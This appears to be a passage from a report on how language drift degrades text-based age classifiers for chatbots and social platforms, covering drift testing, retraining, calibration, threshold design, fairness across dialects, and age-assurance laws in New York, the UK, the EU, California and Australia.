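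One unusual year can distort the result, so repeating the test with several cut-off dates helps. Holzinger and Colletti arrange such results in a grid they call a drift matrix, with a row for each training cut-off and a column for each test period. All tuning should also use data from the training years. When Agarwal and Nenkova tuned a name-recognition model on tweets from the test year, retraining appeared to raise F1 by 6.7 points instead of 5.6.

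Text from a later year may also simply be harder to classify. To allow for this, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, tested pairs of models on the same tweets. Both models in a pair had the same amount of training data, but only one had seen some labelled tweets from the test period. The models without those tweets scored 4.5 points lower in hate speech detection, 2.4 lower in recognising names and 0.8 lower in topic classification, with no difference in sentiment classification. Part of the hate speech gap came from a change in the share of hateful tweets. Because the results vary so much between tasks, a company can't rely on an estimate from another task and has to run the test on age classification itself.

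Error rates for users near 18 should be reported separately. Suppose the test includes 900 adults, of whom 100 are 18 or 19. If the classifier misclassifies 30 of those 100 and 16 of the other 800 as minors, its error rate for all adults is only 5.1%, but its rate for 18- and 19-year-olds is 30%. The company should report results for 16- and 17-year-olds separately for the same reason.

Swapping words can show how much a classifier's decision depends on slang. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word with a recently coined equivalent in 341 sentences and checked whether hate speech detectors changed their answers. Six of 20 models changed more than 10% of their answers, and GPT-4o changed 9.4%. When an age classifier changes its answer, that isn't always a mistake, because the new word may be more common among teenagers. But if swapping one word moves many users across the threshold,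 the company knows to monitor that word.

### Updating the model and its scores

The most direct update is to retrain on a sliding window. The company collects recent messages from people of known age, drops messages more than, say, two years old, trains a new model and repeats this later. Agarwal and Nenkova measured the benefit on Amazon reviews from 2016 to 2018. Replacing training reviews from 2001–2003 with reviews from 2013–2015 raised F1 for negative reviews by 21.9 points with GloVe and 5.0 points with RoBERTa, the stronger pretrained model.

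Old data can still be useful. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of Ukrainian court decisions, found that classifiers lost up to 27.2 percentage points on later decisions. Training one model on each period in order produced a better general classifier than training on any single period, and the model still performed well on earlier decisions. For age classifiers, this should work well with age-graded markers, but old messages would teach the model to link generational markers to outdated ages.

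Continued pretraining doesn't require knowing writers' ages. The developer trains an existing language model further on recent text by having it predict hidden or following words, then trains it again on the labelled examples. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) did the first step in *TimeLMs*, adding 4.2 million tweets every three months. Without updates, their models became almost 10% worse at predicting hidden words after a year, measured by pseudo-perplexity. Each update improved predictions for the newest quarter by 2% to 4%.

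Better word prediction didn't reliably lead to better classification. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested these and other models on recognising names, new labelled tweets helped the models whose pretraining covered the test period about as much as they helped the others (3.5% against 3.8%). *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) also found that pretraining on text from the right period helped no more than pretraining on the right kind of text. *Lifelong Pretraining* (2021), however, found that pretraining on newer tweets improved the prediction of hashtags and emoji.

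The method works better for teaching current models new facts. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on web pages collected after the models' original data ended. F1 on questions about later news rose by 0.043 on average, and average scores on 13 general tasks barely changed. Performance levelled off within the first third of training, so short, repeated runs may be enough. But the training pages were educational, so they probably contained little teenage slang.

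Reweighting suits a change in the mix of users. If minors rise from 10% to 15% of accounts but everyone writes as before, the company can multiply the odds in each score by:

(0.15 ÷ 0.85) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 1.59

A score of 0.40 then becomes 0.51. If users start discussing different topics but the relation between text and age stays the same, the company can instead retrain with more weight on old messages that resemble the new ones. Neither correction helps with a word that was missing from the old messages.

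Recalibration adjusts the scores using a small fresh sample of people whose ages are known. A common version, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If only half the people who score 0.70 turn out to be minors, the adjustment should lower that score to 0.50. A few hundred accounts may be enough because there are only two numbers to fit. But when b is positive, the adjustment keeps everyone in the same order, so a teenager who scored below a teacher still will.

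### Adding a glossary or retrieved examples

A system built on a large language model can get new information through its prompt, without retraining. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads between Reddit communities, includes a prompt that could be adapted for this. The model receives a community's glossary, a message and its context, and has to identify the terms the writer used in their slang sense. It has to leave out literal uses, so "cap" in a message about a baseball cap wouldn't count as slang for lying.

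A word's meaning doesn't show who uses it, so a glossary for age prediction should also give the share of recent users in each age group who wrote the word, and the date of the count.

Retrieved examples are another way to bring a model up to date. Liu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, first pick out new documents that their classifier is unsure about, that differ from the old ones or that contain unfamiliar terms. For each, they retrieve the three most similar old documents with known labels, use synonyms to bring the old and new terminology closer together, and train the classifier further on the result. This is how it affected F1 on documents from the later period:

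| Documents | Old classifier | After the update | Trained on labels from the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 52.9 | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| EU laws | 64.5 | 73.7 | 86.1 |
| Computer science abstracts | 45.9 | 61.6 | 72.2 |

The update recovered between 43% and 60% of the gap without new labels. However, slang has no official thesaurus like those for law and medicine. Swapping a new slang word into an old message from a teenager also assumes that teenagers are the ones who use it.

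The right update therefore depends on what has changed:

| What has changed | Suitable update |
|---|---|
| The share of minors among users | Reweight the scores |
| Scores are too high or too low overall | Recalibrate on a fresh sample |
| Users discuss different topics, but the link between text and age is unchanged | Reweight the training messages |
| New words have appeared | Continue pretraining, or add a glossary or examples |
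| Different ages now use the same words | Retrain on recent messages from people of known age, or add current age counts to the glossary |

### Retraining on the classifier's own guesses

True ages are scarce, so a company may let the classifier label new messages and then train on those labels, which is called self-training or self-labelling. Minors the classifier misses can then enter the new data labelled as adults, teaching the next model to miss more people like them.

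A crude classifier shows how this happens. It adds a point for each word whose users are mostly labelled as minors, subtracts a point for each word whose users are mostly labelled as adults, and flags anyone with a score above zero. At launch it knows only "homework", which is worth one point. A new slang word then appears among 100 minors and 100 adults:

| Words used | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
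| "Homework" only | 50 | 5 |
| Both words | 20 | 0 |
| New word only | 30 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 90 |

The launch model identifies the 70 minors who mention homework and misses the other 30. Of the 55 people who use the new word, it labels 20 as minors and 35 as adults, although 50 are minors. Retraining on the model's own labels gives the new word a score of minus one. The 20 minors who mention homework and also use the new word now score zero, so the new model misses them as well as the original 30, for a total of 50.

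Over the next year, ten more of the teenagers who mention homework start using the new word, and the number of minors missed rises to 60. The model now labels all 65 users of the word as adults, although 60 of them are minors, so a second retraining on these labels reinforces the mistake. Without retraining, the launch model would still have missed only 30.

Real classifiers weigh words more carefully, and some would repeat their old mistakes rather than make new ones. But more data of this kind can't correct those mistakes, because each minor the classifier misses counts as another example of how adults write.

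Self-training can help too, when enough users of a new marker also use an old one that the classifier already recognises. If 40 of the minors had used both words and only 10 the new word alone, the launch model would have labelled 40 of the new word's 55 users as minors. The new word would have gained a point, and the retrained model would have caught the 10 minors the launch model had missed, but it would also have flagged five more adults.

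Self-labelling worked well for name recognition in Agarwal and Nenkova's study. A BERT model trained on tweets from 2014 scored 71.7 on tweets from 2019. Adding tweets from 2018 that the model had labelled itself raised the score to 76.5, slightly above the 76.2 from training only on human-labelled tweets from 2018. Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit in their three collections, where self-labelling changed F1 by −2.1, +0.1 and −0.5 points, possibly because their old classifiers were making many mistakes on the newer documents.

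A company that tries this should keep its original messages with true ages in the training data, as Agarwal and Nenkova did with their human labels. It should add only guesses with strong support, and leave unflagged users unlabelled unless there is positive evidence that they are adults. It also needs a separate sample of true ages for testing, because a model trained on its own mistakes will make predictions that match its labels even when both are wrong. Successful appeals don't solve this problem because they add labels only for adults.

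### Checking each update before release

An update that improves a classifier's average accuracy can still introduce errors in cases it used to get right. In Öncel and colleagues' study, one model went from wrong to right on 25.3% of true-or-false questions about later events, but from right to wrong on 13.1%. Its average improved, but a user relying on the newly wrong answers would have been worse off.

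Zhang and colleagues tested each proposed change to their minor-detection system before adopting it. The language model that proposed changes received the current errors, correct cases to preserve, and the results of recent attempts. A revision had to improve F1, how reliably the system ran, or how well it followed the required steps, without making any of them worse. It also had to keep the output format valid and cause no new failure of a kind the team had ruled out. Of 25 revisions, 14 failed these tests, and the team kept the old version in those cases. People also reviewed the selected versions before the final test.

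F1 rose by an average of about 0.045 on the dialogues used to choose revisions, but by only 0.023 on the final test. Some of the apparent progress probably came from repeatedly choosing whatever worked on the same 833 dialogues. The final test was also harder because it contained only implicit cues.

An age-based service would need a somewhat different gate, because F1 can rise when an update catches many more minors but also flags more adults. The service should set separate limits for missed minors and wrongly flagged adults, and for the newest birth cohorts. It should also remove old test cases over time. If a word has passed from fifteen-year-olds to twenty-five-year-olds, a correct update will do worse on messages from 2026, and a gate built from those messages would reject it.

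### How often to update

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) explains that the best retraining schedule depends on the resources retraining takes, the harm mistakes cause and how well the model will perform in future. For age classifiers, future performance is mostly unknown.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by a rise in errors or by the drift detector ADWIN. When the model stayed frozen between updates, the fixed schedule did better under both sudden and gradual change, leading by 10 to 16 percentage points in simulated data with gradual change. ADWIN often failed to detect gradual change, while the error trigger used most of its allowed updates on noise before the change began. The triggers did better only when the data kept switching back and forth, as it might between school terms and holidays.

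Dasari's experiments assumed that the true answer arrived immediately after every prediction, which is far from true for age. This probably strengthens the argument for retraining on a fixed schedule, which, unlike the triggers, doesn't require true answers to decide when to retrain. The company still needs known ages to do the retraining.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often an age classifier needs updating. The best evidence is still Jaidka and colleagues' small study of tweets, in which the errors for young people changed from one year to the next. That suggests retraining at least once a year, but the study's models were much simpler than those of 2026.

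## Turning an uncertain age score into a rule

Even a well-maintained classifier gives only a probability, so the service has to decide which rules to apply. The right decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Where to put the threshold

Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, M the cost of treating a minor as an adult, and A the cost of treating an adult as a minor. The adult rules have an expected cost of p × M, because they are a mistake only if the user is a minor. The minor rules have an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. The service should apply the minor rules when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

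p > A ÷ (A + M)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as flagging an adult, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

The nine-to-one ratio is a judgement that depends on what the rules do. A flagged adult on ChatGPT gets a more restricted chatbot, while one on Claude can lose their account until they pass an age check. If losing the account is five times as bad as the restrictions, and missing a minor is still nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ (5 + 9), or 0.36.

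When a classifier mistakes a minor for an adult, the harm is what the stricter rules would have prevented, so it also depends on whether those rules work. Fowler describes tests of ChatGPT's teen accounts in which the linked parent received no alert even after an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

A single probability of being under 18 also doesn't show how young the user might be. Suppose we rate the harm of flagging an adult as 1, missing a seventeen-year-old as 2 and missing a thirteen-year-old as 20. One user has a 20% chance of being 17 and is otherwise an adult. The expected harm is 0.4 under the adult rules and 0.8 under the minor rules, so this user should get the adult rules. Another user has an 8% chance of being 13 and is otherwise an adult. The expected harm is 1.6 under the adult rules and 0.92 under the minor rules, so this user should get the minor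 rules. A threshold of 0.1 on the probability of being under 18 would give both users the wrong rules.

### When a score of 0.08 means 0.16

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 8% of users who score 0.08 are minors. Suppose 1,000 accounts have that score, and treating a minor as an adult does nine times as much harm as treating an adult as a minor. Applying the adult rules to all of them would misclassify 80 minors, for a total harm of 720 (80 × 9). Applying the minor rules would misclassify 920 adults, for a total harm of 920. The adult rules are therefore better, which matches the formula, since 0.08 is below the threshold of 0.1.

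Now suppose that language changes until 16% of the users who score 0.08 are minors. The adult rules would miss 160 minors, for a weighted error of 1,440, while the minor rules would flag 840 adults, for a weighted error of 840. The minor rules are now the better choice, but the service keeps applying the adult rules because the reported score is still 0.08.

One new slang word could cause an error of this size for the people who use it. If minors write the word 2.2 times as often as adults and the classifier ignores it, the true odds for its users are 2.2 times the reported odds, so a reported score of 0.08 should be 0.16. The service could compensate by lowering the cut-off on reported scores to about 0.048. But lowering it for everyone would flag many more adults who don't use the word, because their scores aren't affected in the same way.

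### Five ways to use a score

A service doesn't have to sort everyone with one cut-off. The table shows how five designs would treat the same 1,000 accounts, which now include 160 minors instead of 80.

| Design | Treatment of accounts that score 0.08 | Effect of the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off at 0.1 | Adult rules | Misses 160 minors instead of 80 |
| Age check for scores from 0.05 to 0.5, with minor rules until the user passes | Everyone has to prove their age | Extra minors still get the minor rules |
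| Minor rules when confidence is low | Depends on whether 0.08 counts as low confidence | Misses all 160 if it doesn't |
| Different thresholds by request, such as 0.02 for sexual role play and 0.5 for homework | No sexual role play, ordinary homework help | None for these two rules |
| The same protections for everyone | Same as all other accounts | None |

The middle band catches the extra minors, but it also requires 840 adults to verify their age. Ofcom recommends a similar design for services that estimate age. As the law firm Wiggin explains, the service sets a "challenge age", and anyone who appears younger has to take a second check.

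A challenge age gives some protection against drift, but that protection can weaken quickly. Suppose a text classifier's estimates for seventeen-year-olds are right on average and typically off by 3.4 years, as with Sap and colleagues' word list, and that the errors follow a bell curve. With a cut-off at 18, about 41% of seventeen-year-olds would pass as adults. With a challenge age of 25, only 3% would pass without a second check. If the classifier then overestimated their ages by two more years every year, as Jaidka and colleagues found for their youngest users, 8% would pass after one year and 17% after two. The challenge age would also require most people aged 18 to 24 to take the second check.

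OpenAI applies its teen rules when a user's age is in doubt, which protects minors if the classifier becomes less confident as it goes out of date. But an outdated classifier can also be confident and wrong, for instance if it classifies a fifteen-year-old's messages about a new app as an adult's.

When a classifier gives no clear answer, the rule's default can matter more than the classifier. Stewart and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether children in six-second recordings were over 13. Its error rate was 14.7% when they counted every refusal or failure as a child, and 80.1% when they counted each one as an older user.

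Regulators have chosen different defaults for users whose age is unconfirmed. Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states over young people's safety on Instagram and Facebook puts new users under teen rules if they haven't had an age check within 14 days, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2026). Tech Policy Press' *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* explains that New York's social media rules, by contrast, let a platform presume a user is an adult if every method it offers gives an inconclusive result and it has no other knowledge that the user is a minor.

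Setting the threshold according to what the user requests limits the damage from any single error. According to RPC, some UK social media services already do this, asking for an age check only when someone tries to open content or features reserved for adults. This suits erotic role play on a chatbot but would be a bad way to handle a conversation about suicide, because a demand for identification could drive away someone who needs help.

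Only protections that apply to everyone are unaffected by changes in language. California's 2025 chatbot law combines universal protections with age-based ones. Fortune (2025) reports that companies must refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but are required to remind only minors every three hours that they are talking to a chatbot. Universal protections work best when they place little burden on adults. Few adults would object to seeing a crisis line, but many would object if a chatbot refused to write a violent story.

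### Re-scoring and switching back and forth

A service that keeps re-scoring its users has more chances to catch minors but also to make mistakes. If an adult has a 0.5% chance of a false flag each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in three years is about 17%. On ChatGPT, a flagged adult can end the risk of further false flags by verifying their age.

Repeated checks also give minors more chances to pass as older. In one of Stewart and colleagues' tests, Gemini wrongly placed the speaker over 13 in only 6.1% of its answers. But the researchers asked it 27 times about each child, with different background noise, and it made the mistake at least once for 68% of the children. A service that switched an account to the adult rules after one adult score would eventually switch many minors.

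Taking the majority of several scores helps when the errors are random, and it removed all of Gemini's errors in that test. On short classroom recordings, however, the three models misclassified between 12% and 38% of the children in most of their answers, so the majority was still wrong for those children. An outdated slang list causes the same problem because it leads the classifier to misjudge the same person in the same way every month.

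Using one threshold to apply the rules for minors and a lower one to lift them can stop an account from switching back and forth. Suppose a user scores 0.08, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.13 in four successive months. With a single cut-off at 0.1, the account switches three times. If the rules for minors start above 0.1 and end only below 0.05, the account switches once. But a wrongly flagged adult stays flagged for longer.

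Under the Meta settlement, if Meta's monitoring suggests that someone it had classed as an adult is probably a teenager, that person can take another age check or accept the teen rules. The settlement also requires Meta to limit the number of attempts.

### The eighteenth birthday

People's writing doesn't change abruptly when they turn eighteen, so a service can't tell from text when to stop applying its rules for minors. It needs a date of birth for that.

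OpenAI is gradually introducing automatic transitions from teen to adult settings for ChatGPT accounts. It notifies the user about a week before the teen protections end, sends a reminder around that date, and also notifies any linked parent. The protections then switch off by default, and the link to the parent's account ends. The user can turn a sensitive-content filter back on, but this doesn't restore all the teen protections.

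If the date is wrong and the user is still under 18, only the user, not a parent, can verify their age and keep the protections. This is a weak safeguard, because a sixteen-year-old who entered an earlier birth year to get adult access has no reason to correct it.

When the classifier flags someone who gave an adult age, the company has no reliable birthday for them. If they write at 19 the way they did at 17, they may stay under the rules for minors until they verify their age or the company updates the classifier.

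The age of the account partly solves this problem. If the user was at least 13 when they opened it and nobody else has taken it over, they must be an adult five years later, however they write. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so its oldest accounts will be five years old in November 2027.

### What to do automatically after a drift alarm

A drift alarm often shows that something has changed but not which error has increased, so lowering the threshold automatically would be risky. If the alarm went off because adults had started using teenage slang, a lower threshold would flag even more of them.

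Some responses are reasonable whichever type of error has increased. The service could stop moving accounts from the minor rules to the adult rules based on a score alone, while still accepting verified ages and birthdays. It could also stop closing accounts because of a score and restrict them instead. For the riskiest requests, it could widen the band of scores that prompts an age check, for example from 0.05–0.5 to 0.03–0.6. It could also start an audit with true ages straight away.

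Returning to the previous version of the classifier makes sense only if a bad update caused the problem. If language change caused it, the previous version is even more out of date.

These measures should expire after a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless someone reviews the evidence and renews them. Otherwise a false alarm could leave thousands of adults facing extra checks indefinitely. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a plan like this.

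### Who bears the errors

Paying subscribers were among the adults who complained about ChatGPT's age prediction in January 2026. According to TechRadar, many disliked being misjudged by a chatbot and having to hand over more personal information to correct it. The article quotes one Reddit user who called it a "great way to force people to upload selfies" and another who threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for one. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) says YouTube's system had earlier wrongly caught "countless accounts owned by adults". Neither article gives a rate for these errors.

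Their worry about uploading documents is reasonable. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* describes a breach at a contractor for Discord, a chat platform, that may have exposed government-ID photos from about 70,000 users. The contractor had been using the photos to review age appeals. OpenAI's provider deletes images within seven days, which limits the number at risk at any one time but doesn't protect those it still holds.

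Some adults are probably more likely than others to need that remedy. Much of what people call youth slang comes from African American English. Black Americans were using "cap" to mean lying or exaggerating long before teenagers elsewhere took it up.

Suppose 40% of minors and 5% of adults use a slang word, so the classifier multiplies the odds that a writer is a minor by eight when it sees the word. From a forty-five-year-old's other writing, it estimates a 2% chance that she is a minor. Adding the word raises her score to 14%, enough to flag her at a threshold of 10%. But if adults in her community use the word as often as minors do, the word is not evidence of her age, and her score should stay at 2%.

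The classifier could have started flagging her even if her own language never changed. It might have ignored the word for years, until it was retrained on messages from teenagers who had just adopted it. When those teenagers drop the word, the classifier will keep flagging her until it is retrained again. Retraining more often would shorten that delay, but it could also cause the flagging to start sooner.

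No published study appears to have measured whether age classifiers make this mistake more often with speakers of African American English. The studies described so far can't answer the question. Jaidka and colleagues studied only people who spoke English as a primary language and didn't compare dialects, and all of Fruehwald's Philadelphia speakers were white.

Direct evidence is also lacking for second-language writers. Younger writers tend to use shorter words and sentences, so an adult who is still learning English may look younger than they are. Grammar exercises can also look like schoolwork. But a teenager who learned formal English in class may use no slang and look like an adult. Zaman and Garimella's study of users in four countries didn't compare native speakers with learners.

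It is not even clear whether age classifiers would guess too old or too young for autistic adults. Formal, precise writing may make a person look older, but writing at length about a cartoon may make them look younger. Zaman and Garimella's language model tended to treat people's current interests as a sign of youth, but nobody seems to have tested age classifiers on autistic and non-autistic writers of the same age.

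An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. The invented service wrongly flags 5% of its 900,000 adults. If 45,000 of all the adults speak a dialect that the classifier misreads, it could wrongly flag 20% of that group and 4.2% of everyone else, and the overall rate would still be 5%.

Appealing with a selfie can add to the inequality. ComplexDiscovery cites Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who wrote that facial age estimation is more likely to misclassify people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with disabilities that affect their appearance. If the text classifier flags 10% of adults in one group and the selfie check fails 10% of those, 1% of the group remains under the rules for minors. In a group with rates of 5% and 2%, only 0.1% does.

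A company can't find such differences unless it knows which users belong to which group, but collecting data on race or disability from everyone would create a new privacy problem. A better test would use a panel of volunteers who describe their own dialect, first language or disability.

### Inference, verification or neither

Platforms that infer age from behaviour defend the method as the least intrusive option. According to RPC, they told Ofcom that it spares users from handing over personal documents and that collecting documents on a large scale could conflict with data-protection law. Our invented service gives their argument some support, since it wrongly flags 45,000 adults, whereas requiring everyone to verify would affect all 900,000.

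Age inference uses data from everybody, including people who never learn that the service has scored them. In its guidelines on protecting minors, the EU acknowledges that a less accurate method may process more personal data than a more accurate one, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025). Inference may also involve biometrics. Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes ChatGPT's system as biometric age verification "in large-language camouflage", because an adult who appeals may have to take a selfie. Ofcom doesn't recommend inference because a child has to use the service for a while before the system has enough activity to analyse.

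Supporters' strongest argument for verified age is that a birth date stays the same even when teenagers change their slang or an adult writes like a teenager. Verification is also already common. RPC reports that 32 services in Ofcom's review completed 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

Age verification has its own problems. Ofcom suggested that children may be using VPNs or adults' details or accounts to get round the checks. Many people also lack suitable documents. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that screening out minors creates a privacy risk for every user.

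California's Digital Age Assurance Act avoids some of these problems. Parents enter a child's age when setting up a phone or computer, and apps then receive one of four age brackets, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*. The act doesn't require photo ID. Changes in slang won't affect the bracket, but it is only as accurate as the age the parent entered, and it may describe the wrong person if a family shares a tablet.

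EFF objects to both inference and verification. It argues that age checks threaten anonymity and that the Meta settlement requires the company to collect and analyse more information about teenagers when it should be collecting less. EFF would prefer to give users of all ages useful controls, such as time limits and non-personalised feeds.

Another privacy group, EPIC, says by contrast that treating children and adults differently online is sometimes necessary, and it supports age assurance with strict limits on data and prompt deletion. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told PBS that the settlement's age checks were "reasonably good" because they come with measurement, independent testing and goals. EFF's proposal also can't cover protections that adults would refuse and teenagers would switch off.

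Inferring age from text is easiest to justify when the consequences are mild and easy to reverse. An uncertain score is a reasonable basis for reducing graphic content, but a poor one for closing an account or deciding that someone is old enough for erotica, because the score may become less accurate without anyone noticing.

### What the law requires

Most of these laws set no error rate. The clearest numbers come from New York's rules and the Meta settlement.

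| Rule | Maximum share of minors missed | Limit on flagged adults | Testing over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's SAFE for Kids rules | 0.1% at ages 0–7, 1% at 8–13, 2% at 14–15, 8% at 16, 15% at 17 | None | Yearly certification |
| Meta settlement, for Meta's own methods from the second year | 5% at 13–15, 10% at 16–17 | None | Yearly tests |
| UK Online Safety Act | None | None | Regular monitoring |
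| EU Digital Services Act | None | None | Regular review |
| Australia's minimum-age law | None | None | No fixed schedule |

New York's limits take effect on 25 January 2027, according to Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*. They apply to platforms with personalised feeds of users' posts (ZwillGen, *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark*, 2026), so they would not cover an ordinary chatbot. The Meta settlement covers Instagram and Facebook. If the 12% miss rate reported for ChatGPT were the same at every age, it would exceed New York's limits for everyone under 17 but meet the limit for 17-year-olds.

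The two sets of limits aren't directly comparable. ComplexDiscovery notes that the settlement excludes minors who deliberately evade a check, while New York's main limit excludes refusals and inconclusive results. New York's second limit counts inconclusive results, so a company can't meet the standard just by declining to judge hard cases.

Neither limits how many adults a system may flag, so a classifier that labelled every user a minor would satisfy every percentage in the table. New York requires testers to measure this error, but Tech Policy Press argues that future rules should also cap it, and should require tests of the whole chain of checks instead of each method separately. It also notes that companies don't have to publish the results. Companies may not do so voluntarily. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) reports that Meta gave no accuracy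 figures when it announced a system that estimates age from users' photos and videos.

In the UK, Ofcom decided not to set a numerical threshold "at this stage", according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online*. Ofcom asks for technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness, and expects services to test whether machine-learning methods make more errors for some groups than others. Its list of methods that could be highly effective includes facial age estimation and photo-ID matching but not inference from what users write. The UK plans to ban under-16s from social media by spring 2027. A classifier built to separate seventeen-year-olds from eighteen-year-olds would need retraining and retesting for a cut-off of 16.

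The European Commission will use the EU guidelines as a benchmark when it judges whether platforms comply with the Digital Services Act, Tech Policy Press notes, although the guidelines aren't rigid rules. The software company Syrenis summarises the guidelines' accuracy principle as a requirement to measure methods against clear, public metrics and review them regularly.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's governor signed a set of child-safety bills in September, including limits on chatbot sessions. The state's attorney general is still writing key requirements for the social media restrictions, which may eventually include error rates.

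Since December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts. A government-commissioned trial tested age-assurance products before the law took effect but didn't set a binding accuracy standard. The trade body AVPA has since publicised research that it says confirms platforms in Australia aren't deploying age assurance. AVPA's members sell such checks, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

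Yearly testing is the requirement most relevant to language change, but it will show that a text classifier is outdated only if the test messages are recent.
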